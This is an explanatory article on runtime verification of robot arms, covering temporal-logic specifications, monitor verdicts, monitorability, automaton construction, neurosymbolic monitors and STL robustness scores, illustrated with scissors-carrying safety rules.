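# Runtime verification of robot behaviour: how violations of safety rules are detected, and what neurosymbolic monitors add

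## What runtime verification of a robot is

Runtime verification checks whether a machine or program follows its rules while it runs. An engineer writes each rule as a formula with an exact meaning, called a specification, and a separate program compares the formula with what the system did in a single run. It can do this during the run or afterwards, from a record. Engineers first used the method on software and then on spacecraft, drones and robots.

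Take a robot arm that picks objects off a table and puts them into a box while people work nearby. It has three rules:

- **Rule A.** It does not release an object until it is over the box.
- **Rule B.** When a person comes within 1 m, it stops within 0.5 s.
- **Rule C.** While it holds a sharp object, it stays at least 0.5 m from every person.

### One run, from sensors to verdict

Suppose the arm picks up a pair of scissors, and someone walks up to the table while it is carrying them. The sensors leave a time-ordered record of the run, the trace. Here are five moments from it:

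| Time | Gripper | Over the box? | Nearest person | Arm speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | holds scissors | no | 2.0 m | 0.3 m/s |
| 1.0 s | holds scissors | no | 0.9 m | 0.3 m/s |
| 1.4 s | holds scissors | no | 0.7 m | 0 |
| 2.0 s | holds scissors | no | 0.4 m | 0 |
| 6.0 s | opens | yes | 1.8 m | 0 |

The rules are not written in terms of rows and columns, so the next step, called grounding, is to turn the trace into predicates, which are basic statements that are true or false at one moment. "A person is closer than 0.5 m" can be checked with a single comparison. "The gripper holds a sharp object" is harder to check because no joint sensor measures sharpness, so it usually has to be determined from a camera image.

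A formula then joins the predicates with operators that describe timing. Rule C becomes *always (holds a sharp object → nearest person at least 0.5 m away)*, where the arrow means "if, then". Rule A becomes *always (grasps an object → (no release until over the box))*. The operators "always" and "until" belong to linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for the order of events. Rule B includes a deadline. For deadlines and measured quantities, engineers mostly use signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL.

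The program that does the checking is called the monitor. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define it as a device that "reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". For rule C the monitor needs no memory, since each row of the table passes or fails by itself. Rule A does need memory, because whether an open gripper is allowed depends on what came before. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, a benchmark for robot arms in simulation, handle such rules by compiling each formula into a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states, one step for each moment of the trace. An automaton for rule A could have three states: nothing in hand, carrying an object that has not yet reached the box, and rule broken. One of the benchmark's rules is similar to rule A and forbids the robot to let go of an object until the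 object is fully inside the cabinet or container.

On this trace, the verdict for rules A and B is "satisfied". Rule B is satisfied because the arm stood still 0.4 s after the person came within 1 m. At 1.0 s, the only correct verdict on rule B was "not yet decided", since the arm still had half a second to stop. Rule C is violated at 2.0 s by 0.1 m, and an STL monitor can also report this margin, which is called robustness. The arm was motionless at the time, as rule B requires, and the person closed the gap. If this should not count against the robot, the rule needs different wording, because a monitor applies the formula as written.

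Leucker and Schallhart distinguish online monitoring, which checks a run while it is happening, from offline monitoring, which checks recordings of past runs. They also limit runtime verification itself to detecting violations, so responding to an alarm, for example by braking a robot's arm, requires a separate mechanism.

### What a verdict can and cannot establish

Runtime verification checks one run, whereas model checking takes a model of the system and determines whether every possible run of that model satisfies the formula. If a run does not, model checking returns it as a counterexample. For the arm, success would mean a proof that rule B holds however people move about. The proof covers only the model, so if the real brake is slower than the modelled one, the arm could still hit someone. Model checking also takes much more computation than checking a single trace, because the number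 of states to explore tends to explode. Runtime verification needs no model, so, as Bollig (2026) points out in *Runtime Verification*, it can be used on "black-box" systems, which an observer can know only through their executions. Bollig adds that even a decent model can mislead, since it may contain runs that could never happen in reality.

Runtime verification is closer to ordinary testing. A tester picks inputs, runs the system and compares the outputs with the expected ones, usually through checks written by hand for each case. In runtime verification, the check is generated automatically from the formula, and the inputs are whatever the system encounters as it operates. Leucker and Schallhart call it a form of passive testing, and, when the monitor stays in the finished product, "testing forever". With either method, a clean result covers only what happened during the run. An arm that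 freezes before it grasps anything will never break rule A. Huang and colleagues therefore count how often a run *triggers* each rule and divide the number of violations by that count, so that a robot doesn't look safe just because it attempted little.

Anomaly detection is also often called runtime monitoring, but it checks whether the robot's behaviour is unusual or resembles past failures, not whether it breaks a written rule. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) sorts detectors for learned robots by whether they watch the camera input, the internal activations of the robot's neural network, or the actions it predicts. An alarm goes off when a score crosses a threshold calibrated on earlier runs. Such a detector can catch problems that no one thought to write a rule against. But it can also miss an arm carrying scissors past someone's hand, if the arm has always done so, and raise an alarm over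 a box of an unfamiliar colour. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) notes that detectors without written rules have worked on real one-armed and two-armed robots, but that bringing more precise notions of correctness to complex robots is still a research objective.

Engineers can also try to make violations impossible. Some methods synthesise a controller directly from the specification. Others use a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state of the robot, negative in the safe region; if the controller keeps the number below zero, the robot never leaves that region. When the mathematics applies, it gives a far stronger guarantee than a monitor can, because it covers the future. But the guarantee depends on assumptions about how the robot and its surroundings behave, and Manganaris and colleagues warn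 that barrier functions learned from data may lack the properties they are supposed to certify. Rules about meaning are also difficult to enforce this way. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "do not point a knife at a human", which is hard to turn from raw images into a mathematical constraint. A monitor is useful even on a robot with a proven controller, because it can check during operation whether the assumptions behind the proof still hold.

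### From program proofs to learned robots

In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) proposed proving programs correct, including programs that run in parallel, with a logic based on the order of events in time. Around 2000, several groups, including one at NASA's Ames Research Center, began checking single executions of real programs against temporal formulas, because full proofs did not scale to sizeable programs. The field got its name from a workshop in 2001.

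Runtime verification was later applied to robots, starting with those that are hardest to reach. Barringer, Groce and colleagues (2010), in *An Entry Point for Formal Methods*, described work in progress at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory on checking formal specifications against the event logs of the Mars Science Laboratory, the mission that later landed the Curiosity rover. They used logs because the mission already kept them, and fitting monitors into running software takes considerable effort. Rozier (2017), in *On the Evaluation and Comparison of Runtime Verification Tools*, argued for onboard monitors because a rover has to keep going while messages from Earth are delayed, and an unmanned aircraft has no pilot to notice a fault.

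The newer reason is that a robot's policy, the program that turns its observations into movements, is now often a deep neural network trained on demonstrations or by trial and error. Engineers cannot tell from inspecting the network what it will do near a person, and its behaviour may degrade in situations unlike its training data. Proof methods for such networks exist, but according to Manganaris and colleagues the main family, which computes every state the robot could reach, has mostly succeeded only in small simulated domains such as quadrotors and simplified cars. Checking the actual run scales much better but gives a weaker guarantee.

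Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence that this checking finds violations. They audited seven learned policies on 40 tabletop tasks from LIBERO, and five of those policies on 50 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365, running each policy 50 times per task. Depending on the policy, 3–27% of the tabletop runs and 29–42% of the kitchen runs broke at least one rule. Some of these runs completed the task, so a success rate would have counted them as successes without recording the violations. More successful policies broke fewer rules per opportunity on the tabletop tasks. On the kitchen tasks the correlation was, if anything, the reverse, though with five policies it was not statistically significant.

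An exploratory test examined whether safety instructions would stop a single policy from breaking rules in kitchens it had not seen in pretraining. Without safety instructions, the policy succeeded in 43.9% of runs and broke a rule in 71.8%. A short instruction to put safety first reduced violations to 69.4% and success to 26.4%. A long list of safety constraints reduced violations to 65.1% and success to 6.9%. Other policies may respond better to instructions, but this result gives little reason to rely on the robot's own compliance.

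### Where learned components enter the monitor

Huang and colleagues used a simulator that gave them the exact position of every object and a list of every contact. On a physical robot, this information has to come from noisy sensors, and often from a second learned model. A neurosymbolic monitor combines learned components (the "neuro" part), which supply some of the information the check needs, with a symbolic component, which computes the verdict by fixed rules of logic. Such a monitor can use learning in three places.

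A language model can translate a rule such as "keep the scissors away from people" into temporal logic, so engineers don't have to write the formula in a notation that few people read easily. But if the model mistranslates the rule, for example by writing "eventually" instead of "always", the monitor will work correctly but check for the wrong thing.

*Supplying the predicates.* In the system of Ye and colleagues, experts write the rules and a learned model judges the predicates from images, giving each a degree of truth between 0 and 1, such as 0.81 for "the robot holds the scissors". The symbolic part computes "and" by multiplying the degrees. If "a person is near" scores 0.9, the two together score about 0.73, and an operator can see which predicate most affected the result. These rules judge one image at a time, which suits rule C but not rule A, where order matters. In *Runtime Monitoring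 of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write rules about order by joining predicates with temporal operators. Each predicate compares the current camera image with reference images, using a pretrained vision model, and counts as true when they are similar enough. One of the example rules, which is nearly rule A, is that a robot holding an object must not drop it before reaching the deposit box. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) train a model to estimate scores for the building blocks of formulas from images. A fixed procedure can then evaluate any formula made of those blocks without retraining the model.

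When a person is 0.9 m away, the arm has half a second to obey rule B. A learned model of how people walk could predict the next second or two of the trace, and the monitor could warn earlier by evaluating the formula on the extended trace. Some warnings will then be about violations that never happen.

Asking a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and answers in text) whether a scene looks safe is not neurosymbolic in this sense, because the model answers without evaluating a formula. Ye and colleagues object that such answers are hard to verify and carry no formal guarantee by themselves. A neurosymbolic monitor can also be wrong. If the vision model mistakes the scissors for a spoon, the monitor will report that rule C holds, even though its logic is correct.

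### Counting a monitor's mistakes

So a monitor with learned parts needs a test of its own. Suppose someone records 100 runs of the arm, watches them all, and finds that the arm broke rule C in 20. The monitor's alarms compare with that judgement as follows:

| | Rule C broken | Rule C kept |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 8 |
| No alarm | 4 | 72 |

The monitor raised 8 false alarms and missed 4 violations. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, 16 of 24, or 0.67. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor caught, 16 of 20, or 0.80. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.73 here. F1 stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a monitor can't score well by sounding an alarm on every run. It would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 0.20 and its F1 only 0.33. The share of correct verdicts is a worse measure,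 because a monitor that never raised an alarm would still reach 80%, compared with 88% for this one.

Precision also depends on how common violations are. The same monitor catches 80% of violations and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe runs. If the arm breaks rule C in one run out of 100, only about 7% of the monitor's alarms are correct. On a test set split evenly between good and bad runs, its precision would be 89%. *Progress Probes $P^2$* uses an even split in its tests, with 600 runs, half of them failures. This is sensible for comparing detectors but a poor basis for estimating how often an operator will face a false alarm.

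Two monitors can also have the same F1 even though one misses more violations. Suppose an engineer makes the monitor in the table more sensitive, so that it catches all 20 violations instead of 16 but raises 15 false alarms instead of 8. Recall rises from 0.80 to 1.00 and precision falls from 0.67 to 0.57, but F1 stays at 0.73. For an arm holding scissors, most people would accept the extra false alarms to avoid missing 4 violations.

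## When a recorded run counts as a violation

An LTL formula is evaluated on an infinite run, but every recording ends. This causes little trouble for rule C, because scissors 0.4 m from a person break the rule whatever happens next. Rule B is harder to judge if the recording ends while a person is near and the arm is still moving, because the arm may have been about to brake.

### What LTL formulas mean

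LTL treats a run as a sequence of moments, at each of which some predicates are true and the rest are false. Formulas combine predicates with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if, then" (→), and with four operators for time:

| Operator | Symbol | Holds at a given moment if |
|---|---|---|
| next | X p | p holds at the following moment |
| always | G p | p holds now and at every later moment |
| eventually | F p | p holds now or at some later moment |
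| until | p U q | q holds now or at some later moment, and p holds at every moment before that |

Next and until are the only basic temporal operators. F p is short for "true U p", and G p is short for ¬F ¬p. A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the run's first moment.

With short names for the predicates, rule C is G (sharp → far) and rule A is G (grasp → (¬release U box)), where "box" means that the arm is over the box. Operators can also be nested, as in G F home, which means that the arm keeps returning to its home position, because at every moment another return is still to come.

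The formula for rule A differs from the English rule in two ways. First, p U q requires q to happen at some point, so an arm that picks up the scissors and holds them forever violates the formula without dropping anything. To avoid this, an engineer can use the "weak until", p W q, which also holds if p stays true forever. Second, the formula constrains the arm only until it reaches the box, so the arm can pass over the box, move on and drop the scissors on the floor without a violation. The shorter formula G (release → box) rules that out.

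### Safety and liveness

Rule C is a safety property, which means that every run that breaks it has a finite beginning after which no continuation could make the run satisfy the rule. A liveness property is one that no finite beginning can break. An example is "The arm is eventually over the box", since the arm could still get there no matter how much time has passed.

Many rules combine a safety property with a liveness property. For example, ¬release U box is equivalent to (¬release W box) ∧ F box, where the first part is a safety property and the second is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved in the 1980s that every property of infinite runs can be split this way. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives a different proof, checked by computer. The split matters for monitoring because only a violation of the safety part can trigger an alarm.

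Co-safety is the counterpart of safety. If a run satisfies a co-safety property, some finite beginning of the run already proves it. F box is a co-safety property, since a single moment over the box is enough to satisfy it.

### Three verdicts

The usual definition of a monitor's verdict comes from Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011). Given the events so far and a formula, the verdict is:

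- **violated** if no infinite continuation satisfies the formula;
- **satisfied** if every infinite continuation satisfies it;
- **undecided** in all other cases.

A verdict of "violated" or "satisfied" is therefore final. It also comes at the earliest possible moment, sometimes before the first event. For a rule that the arm must eventually release the scissors and must never release anything, the correct verdict is "violated" from the start, because no run can meet both requirements.

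Amjad and colleagues describe "undecided" as the absence of a truth value. It does not mean that the rule is half broken, and it is quite different from the numerical scores that some monitors give for how close a run came to a violation.

A monitor cannot work out the verdict on a formula by combining the verdicts on its parts. For example, before the first event, both halves of "the gripper is eventually open, or it is eventually not open" are undecided, but the whole formula is certain to be true. Both halves of "the arm is eventually over the box, or it is eventually at home" are also undecided, and so is the whole formula. The monitor therefore has to evaluate the formula as a whole, and the standard way to do this is to turn it into an automaton.

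### Building a monitor for rule A

For a single carry, starting just after the arm has grasped the scissors, the formula is ¬release U box. Bauer and colleagues work through a formula of the same form, which forbids a C++ program from starting a thread until it has finished initialising. Their construction has six steps.

1. Write down the formula and its negation. Here the negation means that the arm either never gets over the box or releases the object before it does.
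2. Translate both into Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton is a finite graph that reads infinite runs, and it accepts a run if some path for that run passes through marked states infinitely often.
3. In each graph, discard every state from which the automaton can accept no infinite run. If a path still remains after the events so far, then some continuation satisfies the formula (or, in the other graph, its negation).
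4. Make both graphs deterministic, so that each event leads to exactly one next state.
5. Run the two side by side. If the formula's graph has no path left, the verdict is "violated". If the negation's graph has none left, it is "satisfied". While both have one, it is "undecided".
6. Merge states that always lead to the same verdicts. In the thread example this reduces four states to three.

For the single carry, the result is this automaton:

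| State | Verdict | Release away from the box | Arm over the box | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying | undecided | go to Dropped | go to Arrived | stay |
| Dropped | violated | stay | stay | stay |
| Arrived | satisfied | stay | stay | stay |

Suppose the gripper opens too early:

| Event | State afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The arm lifts the scissors | Carrying | undecided |
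| 2. It moves towards the box | Carrying | undecided |
| 3. A person walks up and the arm stops | Carrying | undecided |
| 4. The gripper opens 10 cm short of the box | Dropped | violated |
| 5. The empty arm moves over the box | Dropped | violated |

The fifth event comes too late to change the verdict. If the last two events had happened in the opposite order, the verdict would have been "satisfied" from the fourth event on.

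The formula for Rule A begins with "always", so the rule covers every carry. When the arm reaches the box, the automaton moves to a state with nothing pending, and the next grasp returns it to Carrying. However many objects the arm has delivered, it could still drop the next one, so the monitor can never report "satisfied", only "violated" or "undecided".

This automaton is the same whether rule A uses the ordinary until or the weak one. An arm that holds the scissors forever breaks the ordinary version, but the monitor would report "undecided" forever, as it would for an arm that delivers everything correctly. Bauer and colleagues point out that this ambiguity cannot arise with safety properties, because every violation of a safety property eventually shows.

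### Rule B with and without its deadline

Without its time limit, rule B becomes G (near → F stopped), which means that whenever a person is within 1 m, the arm eventually stops. Any recording can continue in a way that satisfies this formula, with the arm standing still forever, or in a way that breaks it, with the arm moving forever beside a person. The verdict is therefore always "undecided", even after the arm has moved beside someone for an hour without stopping. For this formula, the six-step construction produces an automaton with a single state. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives a similar example for a drone that must arrive at its destination and leave it infinitely often.

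The deadline makes Rule B a safety property. If a person comes within 1 m at 1.0 s and the arm has not stopped by 1.5 s, no continuation of the run can satisfy the rule, so the verdict is "violated".

LTL has no clock, but if the sensors deliver 20 samples a second, an engineer can express half a second as ten nested "next" operators: stopped ∨ X (stopped ∨ X (...)). Metric temporal logic (MTL) avoids this by attaching a time interval to "until" or "eventually", and signal temporal logic does the same for measured quantities. Timed logics must also assume that time keeps advancing, because in theory infinitely many events could fit into less than half a second, and then the deadline would never pass. A similar problem can occur on a real robot if the monitor only runs when a sensor message arrives. If the messages stop at 1.3 s, the monitor never registers the missed deadline, so it needs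 its own timer.

### Which rules a monitor can check

Bauer and colleagues call a formula monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation would lead to a final verdict. Rule B without its deadline is not monitorable, but every safety property is, as Bollig shows. At any point in a run, if every continuation satisfies the formula, or none does, the verdict is already final. Otherwise some continuation violates the formula, and because the formula is a safety property, the violation can be detected after finitely many events.

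*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires a monitor that catches every violation or one that confirms every satisfaction. Rule A with the ordinary until is monitorable under Bauer and colleagues' definition, since the arm could always drop something next, but not under the stricter one, since no monitor can catch the violation when the arm holds the scissors forever.

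| Rule | Can a monitor catch every violation? | Can it confirm every satisfaction? | Monitorable for Bauer and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule C | yes | no | yes |
| One carry, ordinary until | no | yes | yes |
| Rule A, ordinary until | no | no | yes |
| Rule A, weak until | yes | no | yes |
| Rule B, no deadline | no | no | no |
| Rule B, 0.5 s deadline | yes | no | yes |

For formulas in MTL, Amara and colleagues give a test that uses only the formula's text. They rewrite the formula with "until" as the only temporal operator, ignore every "until" that has a time limit, and count the negations that enclose each of the others. If all the counts are odd, a monitor can catch every violation; if all are even, it can confirm every satisfaction. Rule B without its deadline becomes ¬(true U ¬(¬near ∨ (true U stopped))). One negation encloses the outer "until" and two enclose the inner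 one, so the formula meets neither condition. With the deadline, the inner "until" is ignored and the only remaining count is one, so a monitor can catch every violation of the rule.

Monitorable formulas can still be useless to monitor. Suppose someone takes rule B without its deadline and adds an exception, so that the rule counts as satisfied once anyone presses the emergency stop. The formula is now monitorable by Bauer and colleagues' definition, because someone could always press the button next. But the monitor could only report that someone had pressed it. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz, 2015) illustrates the general problem with a three-state monitor that waits for a symbol that never occurs. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) proposes a stronger requirement that limits how many more events may pass before a final verdict.

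Unmonitorable rules are common in practice. Bauer and colleagues applied their construction to 97 LTL formulas from a survey of specifications in real projects, and for 43 of them the automaton had a single state with the verdict "undecided". The formulas came from software design in general, so the share among robot rules may differ. But "every request eventually gets a response" is a natural rule to write for a robot, and a monitor built from it will never raise an alarm.

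### What to do about undecided rules

The simplest remedy is to add a deadline, as rule B does. This makes the rule stricter, and somebody has to justify the chosen time limit. Other remedies keep the formula and change how the monitor evaluates it.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, split "undecided" into "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated", depending on whether the formula would hold if the run ended now. For rule B without its deadline, the verdict is "presumably violated" while the arm moves near a person and "presumably satisfied" once it stops. An operator can therefore see that a demand is still open, which a permanent "undecided" would hide. However, these verdicts can flip with the next event. Amjad and colleagues object that they can also be arbitrary. If the rule is that a light must come on again and again, and the light blinks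 steadily, the verdict depends on whether the recording stopped while the light was on.

Finite-trace semantics treats the recording as the complete run. "Eventually" then means "before the end of the recording", and every formula is either true or false. This interpretation suits a finished task. The run with the scissors, which ended when the gripper opened over the box, satisfies rules A and B in this sense, but the three-valued verdict on both would still be "undecided". *Neuro-Symbolic Learning from Temporal Sequences in Safety-Critical Systems* (Lorello, Carnevali and colleagues, 2025) uses finite-trace logic to label sequences of 10 to 25 steps, and one of its rules has the same form as rule B without the deadline.

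With finite-trace semantics, the verdict now depends on where the recording ends. If it ends at 1.0 s, just as the person comes within 1 m, rule B counts as violated even though the arm would have stopped in time. The choice of "until" now matters too, because an arm still carrying the scissors when the recording ends violates rule A with the ordinary "until" but satisfies it with the weak one. Finite-trace semantics therefore suits recordings of whole tasks much better than monitoring a task in progress.

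A third possibility is to write rules about the past. Past-time LTL has operators such as "since", written S, where p S q holds if q was true at some moment up to now and p has been true ever since. In this form rule A is G (release → (¬grasp S box)), meaning that whenever the arm releases an object, it must have been over the box since its last grasp. The monitor can evaluate the part in brackets immediately. Checking it also takes little computation, because p S q is true now if q is true now, or if p is true now and p S q was true a moment ago. The monitor therefore needs to store only one bit for each part of the formula. But past-time rules of this kind can express only safety properties. Rule B can be written this way only if it has a deadline (no person has been within 1 m for the last half second while the arm moved throughout).

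A model of the robot can also settle some cases. The three verdicts are based on every imaginable continuation of a run, including ones this robot could never produce. Bollig's more general definition includes only the continuations that a model of the system allows. If the model rules out any arm movement after the power relay trips, a tripped relay confirms rule B even without a deadline. Such a verdict is only as reliable as the model, and one attraction of runtime verification was that it did not require a model.

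### What the automaton costs

The six-step construction can produce very large monitors. The Büchi automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and making it deterministic can cause a second exponential increase. In the worst case, a formula of length n produces a monitor with on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ states. No other construction can avoid this worst case, because some formulas require a deterministic monitor of doubly exponential size.

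Bauer and colleagues found little sign of the problem in their sample. For the 54 formulas that a monitor could decide, the number of states was about the same as the length of the formula, and most of the automata had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total. When an automaton gets too big, their software can avoid the second blow-up by tracking the set of states that the non-deterministic automaton could be in. This saves memory but requires more work at each event.

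Another approach, called formula progression, rewrites the formula after every event instead of using an automaton. If the arm is carrying an object and nothing relevant happens, ¬release U box stays unchanged. If the arm reaches the box, the formula becomes "true", and if the arm drops the object first, it becomes "false". Amjad and colleagues proved that this gives exactly the three verdicts, provided that the program detects every formula that is always true or always false. Detecting these formulas takes the most computation. Programs that apply only basic simplifications after each step are fast, but they sometimes report "undecided" for longer than necessary, and in rare cases the formula still grows exponentially.

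*A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) describes a similar trade-off. Its simplified three-valued evaluation takes polynomial time but cannot detect tautologies or contradictions.

Checking in advance whether a rule is monitorable is also difficult. According to Diekert and colleagues, for LTL formulas this is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and the best known method may need an exponential amount. For timed rules, *Time for Timed Monitorability* proves that no algorithm can decide the question for every non-deterministic timed automaton, though one exists for deterministic ones. The difficulty hardly matters for a handful of robot rules in LTL, since an engineer can build the automaton and check that every state has a path to a final verdict.

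### A rule that no single run can decide

Suppose a fourth rule requires the arm to react to everyone in the same way, whatever they are wearing. In one recording, a person in dark overalls walks up and the arm stops after 0.45 s, which satisfies rule B. An arm that takes 0.45 s for everybody could have produced this recording, but so could an arm that takes 0.45 s for dark overalls and 0.3 s for a bright vest. Only the first arm follows the fourth rule, so no monitor that reads just this recording can determine whether the arm breaks the rule, however long the recording continues.

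An LTL formula describes one run at a time, so it cannot express the new rule, which concerns what the arm would have done if the person had worn something else. Computer scientists call a rule that relates several runs a hyperproperty. HyperLTL, an extension of LTL, can express this one by comparing two runs: for all runs π and π′, if the person follows the same path in both, the arm moves at the same speed in both. Bollig refers to existing methods for monitoring such formulas.

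Two recordings can refute the rule if the people in them followed the same path and the arm reacted differently, but no number of recordings can confirm it for an arm whose inner workings are unknown, since the next pair could violate it. Two people never walk up to a table in exactly the same way, so on a physical robot the rule would need a tolerance for path and speed. In a simulator, an engineer can replay the same approach and change only the clothes.

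## Measuring how far a robot is from a violation

An arm that carries scissors 0.49 m from a person breaks rule C, and so does an arm that carries them 0.05 m away. A monitor that reports only whether the rule was broken gives both arms the same verdict. It also doesn't distinguish an arm that stayed 3 m away from one that stayed 0.51 m away and would have broken the rule if the person had swayed. In signal temporal logic (STL), a monitor can compute a robustness score, a number that measures by how much the arm kept or broke the rule.

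### From readings to a score

*Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced STL for quantities that vary continuously, such as distance or voltage. An STL predicate compares a reading, or a function of several readings, with a threshold. Formulas combine predicates using the operators of LTL, except "next", and each temporal operator can have a time window. Rule B becomes G (near → F[0, 0.5] stopped), with the window in seconds. STL was at first a tool for electronics. Their later overview, *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, has an example much like rule B, in which a signal must fall below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and then stay there for at least 300.

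STL formulas were originally either true or false. Fainekos and Pappas (2009) defined the score for metric temporal logic in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, and the same definition works for STL. They start from two signals that both obey the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One signal passes both thresholds by a wide margin and the other barely passes them, so a little noise makes the second one fail.

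The calculation starts with the predicates and works outwards:

| Formula | Score at a given moment |
|---|---|
| distance ≥ 0.5 m | the distance minus 0.5 m |
| not p | the score of p with its sign changed |
| p and q | the lower of the two scores |
| p or q | the higher of the two scores |
| always p | the lowest score of p from now on, or within the time window |
| eventually p | the highest score of p from now on, or within the time window |

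"Until" combines these operations. For each moment when q could end the wait, the monitor takes the lower of q's score at that moment and p's lowest score before it. The score of p U q is the highest of these results. According to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), this definition of robustness, which uses minima and maxima, is the most common in testing and monitoring.

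### Rule C, sample by sample

Suppose the arm holds scissors throughout, and a sensor measures the distance to the nearest person every 0.1 s:

| Time | Distance | Margin | Lowest margin so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 0.90 m | 0.40 m | 0.40 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.72 m | 0.22 m | 0.22 m |
| 0.2 s | 0.55 m | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| 0.3 s | 0.46 m | −0.04 m | −0.04 m |
| 0.4 s | 0.58 m | 0.08 m | −0.04 m |

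Rule C is G (sharp → far), where G means "always" and "sharp → far" means "not sharp, or far". "Sharp" has no natural margin, so the monitor can score it as plus infinity when true and minus infinity when false. "Or" takes the higher of its two scores. While the arm holds scissors, "not sharp" scores minus infinity, so the result is the distance margin. With an empty gripper, the result would be plus infinity, and the sample could not lower the rule's overall score. "Always" takes the lowest of the five margins, so rule C scores −0.04 m.

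That minimum comes from one sample, so the monitor can also report that the violation happened at 0.3 s. For formulas with more parts, Zhang, An and colleagues (2023), in *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, collect every pair of a predicate and a moment that contributed to the violation. Here the pairs are "sharp" and "far", both at 0.3 s. In one of their examples, a car must slow down within 5 time units whenever its speed exceeds 10. If the car breaks this rule, the list contains the moments when it was too fast and the moments when it should have been slowing down but wasn't. An engineer can use the list to find the relevant part of a recording.

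### What the score guarantees

A positive score means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that the run violates it. A score of zero can mean either. For example, a person exactly 0.5 m away satisfies "at least 0.5 m" and violates "more than 0.5 m", but both predicates score zero.

Fainekos and Pappas proved that any run that differs from the recorded one by less than the size of the score, at every moment, gets the same verdict. In the example, every run whose distances are within 4 cm of the recorded ones also breaks rule C. If the sensor is accurate to 3 cm, the arm did break the rule, but a sensor with errors of 5 cm could have recorded a permitted 0.51 m as 0.46 m.

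The guarantee holds because taking minima and maxima never enlarges an error. If the score of every predicate is off by at most 3 cm, the score of the whole formula is also off by at most 3 cm. Hoxha and colleagues use this property to put guaranteed bounds on scores that a model predicts from images.

A rule's score shows how far the robot is from a violation only if each predicate's score is a real distance from its threshold, as in Fainekos and Pappas's definition. STL allows any function of the readings, so an engineer could write "far" as distance² − 0.25 ≥ 0, which is true in exactly the same cases as distance ≥ 0.5 m. At 0.90 m this predicate scores 0.56, but a change of only 0.45 m would break the rule.

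The guarantee also covers only disturbances to measured values, so it does not cover a vision model that mistakes the scissors for a spoon. It does not cover changes in timing either, because Fainekos and Pappas compare runs whose readings have the same time stamps. A controller that reacts 0.2 s late can break rule B even if it passes only through speeds that also occurred in the original run.

Sampling also misses what happens between readings. Suppose a person and the arm can approach each other at up to 2 m/s, so the distance changes by at most 0.2 m between two samples. Fainekos and Pappas proved that the score of the continuous run is then within 0.2 m of the sampled score, as long as the samples are evenly spaced, the formula's time limits are multiples of the spacing, and the recording is long enough for the formula. In the example, the sampled violation is certain because the person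 was 0.46 m away at 0.3 s, but the scissors may have come closer just before or after.

This matters more when a run appears to have no violations. If the fourth reading had been 0.52 m, rule C would have scored 0.02 m, but the distance could still have dropped below 0.5 m between readings. At this sampling rate, only a sampled score above 0.2 m would rule that out. With 200 readings a second, the distance could change by only 0.01 m between readings, so a score of 0.02 m would be enough. Sampling too slowly can even make a formula meaningless. For example, "always p, from 1 s to 2 s" comes out true if no reading falls in that second.

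Even when all the conditions hold, the score can understate the real margin. Suppose the arm slides along a rail and is allowed in either of two overlapping zones, one from −1 m to 2 m and the other from −2 m to 1 m. At position 0 it is 1 m from the nearest edge of each zone, so "zone one or zone two" scores 1 m, but the arm would have to move 2 m to leave both. The error is on the safe side, and a satisfied formula that uses only "and" and "always" has no error.

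### Long breaches and short ones

The "always" operator keeps only the lowest margin, so a breach lasting one reading can score the same as a breach lasting a minute. The table compares four ways of measuring one-minute runs that have ten readings a second. In the first and third runs, the margin is 0.40 m at all the other readings.

| Run | Lowest margin | Average margin | Summed shortfall | Time in breach |
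|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm too close for one sample | −0.04 m | 0.40 m | 0.004 m·s | 0.1 s |
| 4 cm too close throughout | −0.04 m | −0.04 m | 2.4 m·s | 60 s |
| 40 cm too close for one sample | −0.40 m | 0.40 m | 0.04 m·s | 0.1 s |

Averaging the margins gives the first two runs different scores. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) and *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) both develop average-based scores. But a plain average can be positive for a run that broke the rule, as in the first and third rows, which is a serious defect for a safety rule. A designer can restore the sign by averaging only the shortfalls once any margin is negative, but the score still no longer measures how large a disturbance the verdict can withstand.

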